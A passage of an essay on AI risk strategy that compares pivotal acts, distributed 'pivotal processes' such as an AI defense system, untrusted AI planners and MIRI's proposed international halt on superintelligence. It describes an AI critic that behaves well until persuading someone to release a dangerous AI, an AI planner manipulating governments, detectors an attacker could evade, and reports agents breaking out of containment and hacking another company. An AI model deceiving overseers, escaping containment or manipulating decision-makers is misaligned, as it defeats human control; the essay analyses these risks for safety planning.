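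Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices is ready to use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. The system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed and installed parts of it. Critch doesn't claim that the example is adequate as it stands or that humanity will manage to coordinate.

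Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounds less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked what "way more secure" means, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said people couldn't tell whether Critch's proposal was less scary until Critch made it less vague. The objection to this example is fair, because people can't check a plan that leaves out enforcement. But it doesn't show that every distributed plan needs a world dictatorship.

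Two commenters considered whether anyone could make the monitoring system secure. One, who works on hardware and software systems, suggested precautions such as blocking unexpected network traffic, encrypting alerts and having a person review each alert before the system acts. Engineers could check all of these. But the commenter wasn't convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour. The other pointed out that an imprecise detector would either shut down nearly every computer or miss the AI. A precise one would need updates to keep up with new AI systems, and each update would give an attacker another opportunity.

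Kosoy prefers the term "AI defense system", partly because she thinks talk of pivotal acts invites unproductive political arguments. She doubts that having AI critics compete to find flaws would make the AI running such a system safe. A critic might behave well almost all the time and then, at a crucial moment, persuade someone to release a dangerous AI, when it would be too late to retrain the critic.

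Many modest contributions can together be decisive, but only if they keep reducing the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year, humanity has about a 12% chance of surviving for twenty years. If people cut the yearly risk to 5% and it stays there, that chance rises to 36%, but the acute risk period continues. If they instead halve the risk every year, starting from 10%, humanity has about an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely.

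People disagree about whether one decisive plan or many smaller ones is more realistic. Raemon thinks that many vaguely helpful plans, even combined, wouldn't get humanity out of the acute risk period. Another participant in the discussion compares AI to a nuclear power station, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection rather than one heroic intervention.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wants people to consider both pivotal acts and pivotal processes, but expects them to need something closer to a single act. He worries that extra steps and institutions would give a plan more ways to fail and slow down the most careful developers. He estimated that if humanity survives, there is a 2–5% chance that a pivotal process is the reason. A critic in the same thread gave pivotal acts roughly the same chance of being the solution. Neither figure comes from a calculation, so they mostly show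 how much the two sides disagree.

An untrusted planner is most useful here for contributions that people can check separately, such as repairs to widely used software. Contributions that depend on each other are harder to check, and nobody has yet described a set of checkable contributions that would clearly end the danger.

### An agreed halt

MIRI now promotes a plan that needs no AI planner. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI began to shift its focus from technical research to policy and public communication in mid-2023. In November 2025, its governance researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), an example of an agreement to halt progress towards *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. A coalition led by the United States and China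 would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using current, safe applications. The halt would last until developers could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

A halt would be decisive if it held, but people would still need a way to use the time. Yudkowsky would use it to augment human intelligence because he doesn't expect people as they are now to solve alignment on paper or by experimenting on weak, safe systems.

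The full report is just over fifty pages long, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), and people can judge most of the plan as they would any other treaty. It is harder to judge whether inspectors would catch cheating. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that verifying compliance would be difficult, particularly where inspectors must distinguish benign AI work from dangerous work.

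The table compares the halt with the other candidates.

| Candidate | Checkable? | Beyond people unaided? | Decisive? | Safe without trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that proves chosen theorems | Yes, by machine | Yes, for some theorems | No known use is | Yes, if its refusals can't steer people |
| AI alignment research | Where good tests exist | Possibly, at least through cheap labour | Only if it works on far more capable AI and others use it | Only where people can measure the result |
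| Many contributions, including an AI defense system | Some parts | Some parts | Only if the risk keeps falling | Some parts |
| Agreed international halt | Mostly | No, apart from winning consent | Yes, if it holds | Yes, because there is no planner |

The halt fits the claim well. People devised it, can check it and can attempt it without AI. Governments already know how to pass laws, negotiate treaties and send inspectors. They could carry out the plan if enough of them agreed to it, so an AI that proposed the same plan would add nothing. If "could" also requires that governments be willing, the halt is a plan that people can check but can't yet carry out, because too few governments agree to it.

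Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Understanding the plan, and even favouring it, may not be enough to get it carried out. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. If every developer took this position, none would stop first, even though all would be willing to stop together.

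Consent can also take a long time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, cites arms-control agreements such as the 1991 START treaty as precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START intermittently for nine years. A negotiation that long would be far too slow if it began only when the first developer had AGI, since Yudkowsky expects rivals to catch up within about two years.

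But consent can grow without anyone finding a better plan. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes a bill to prohibit superintelligence that a British MP introduced on 8 September 2026, and similar legislation that two members of the US Congress announced. Miotti, who runs a group that campaigns for a ban, says lawmakers began to take the danger seriously after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a public warning. That followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked into another company. This somewhat supports Christiano's view that convincing demonstrations of the danger can reduce it, although neither a bill nor an announcement is an international agreement.

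An AI planner could try to win consent by persuading governments, but people would then have to trust it not to manipulate them. It would be safer to have it design better equipment for inspecting data centres. Each government's engineers could take the equipment apart and test it, and they would have good reason to look for sabotage no matter who designed it. Such a device could be something people couldn't design unaided but could check and use safely without trusting the AI. It would be decisive only if fear of cheating is the main thing stopping governments from agreeing to end the race, because better inspections won't persuade governments that would rather win it.
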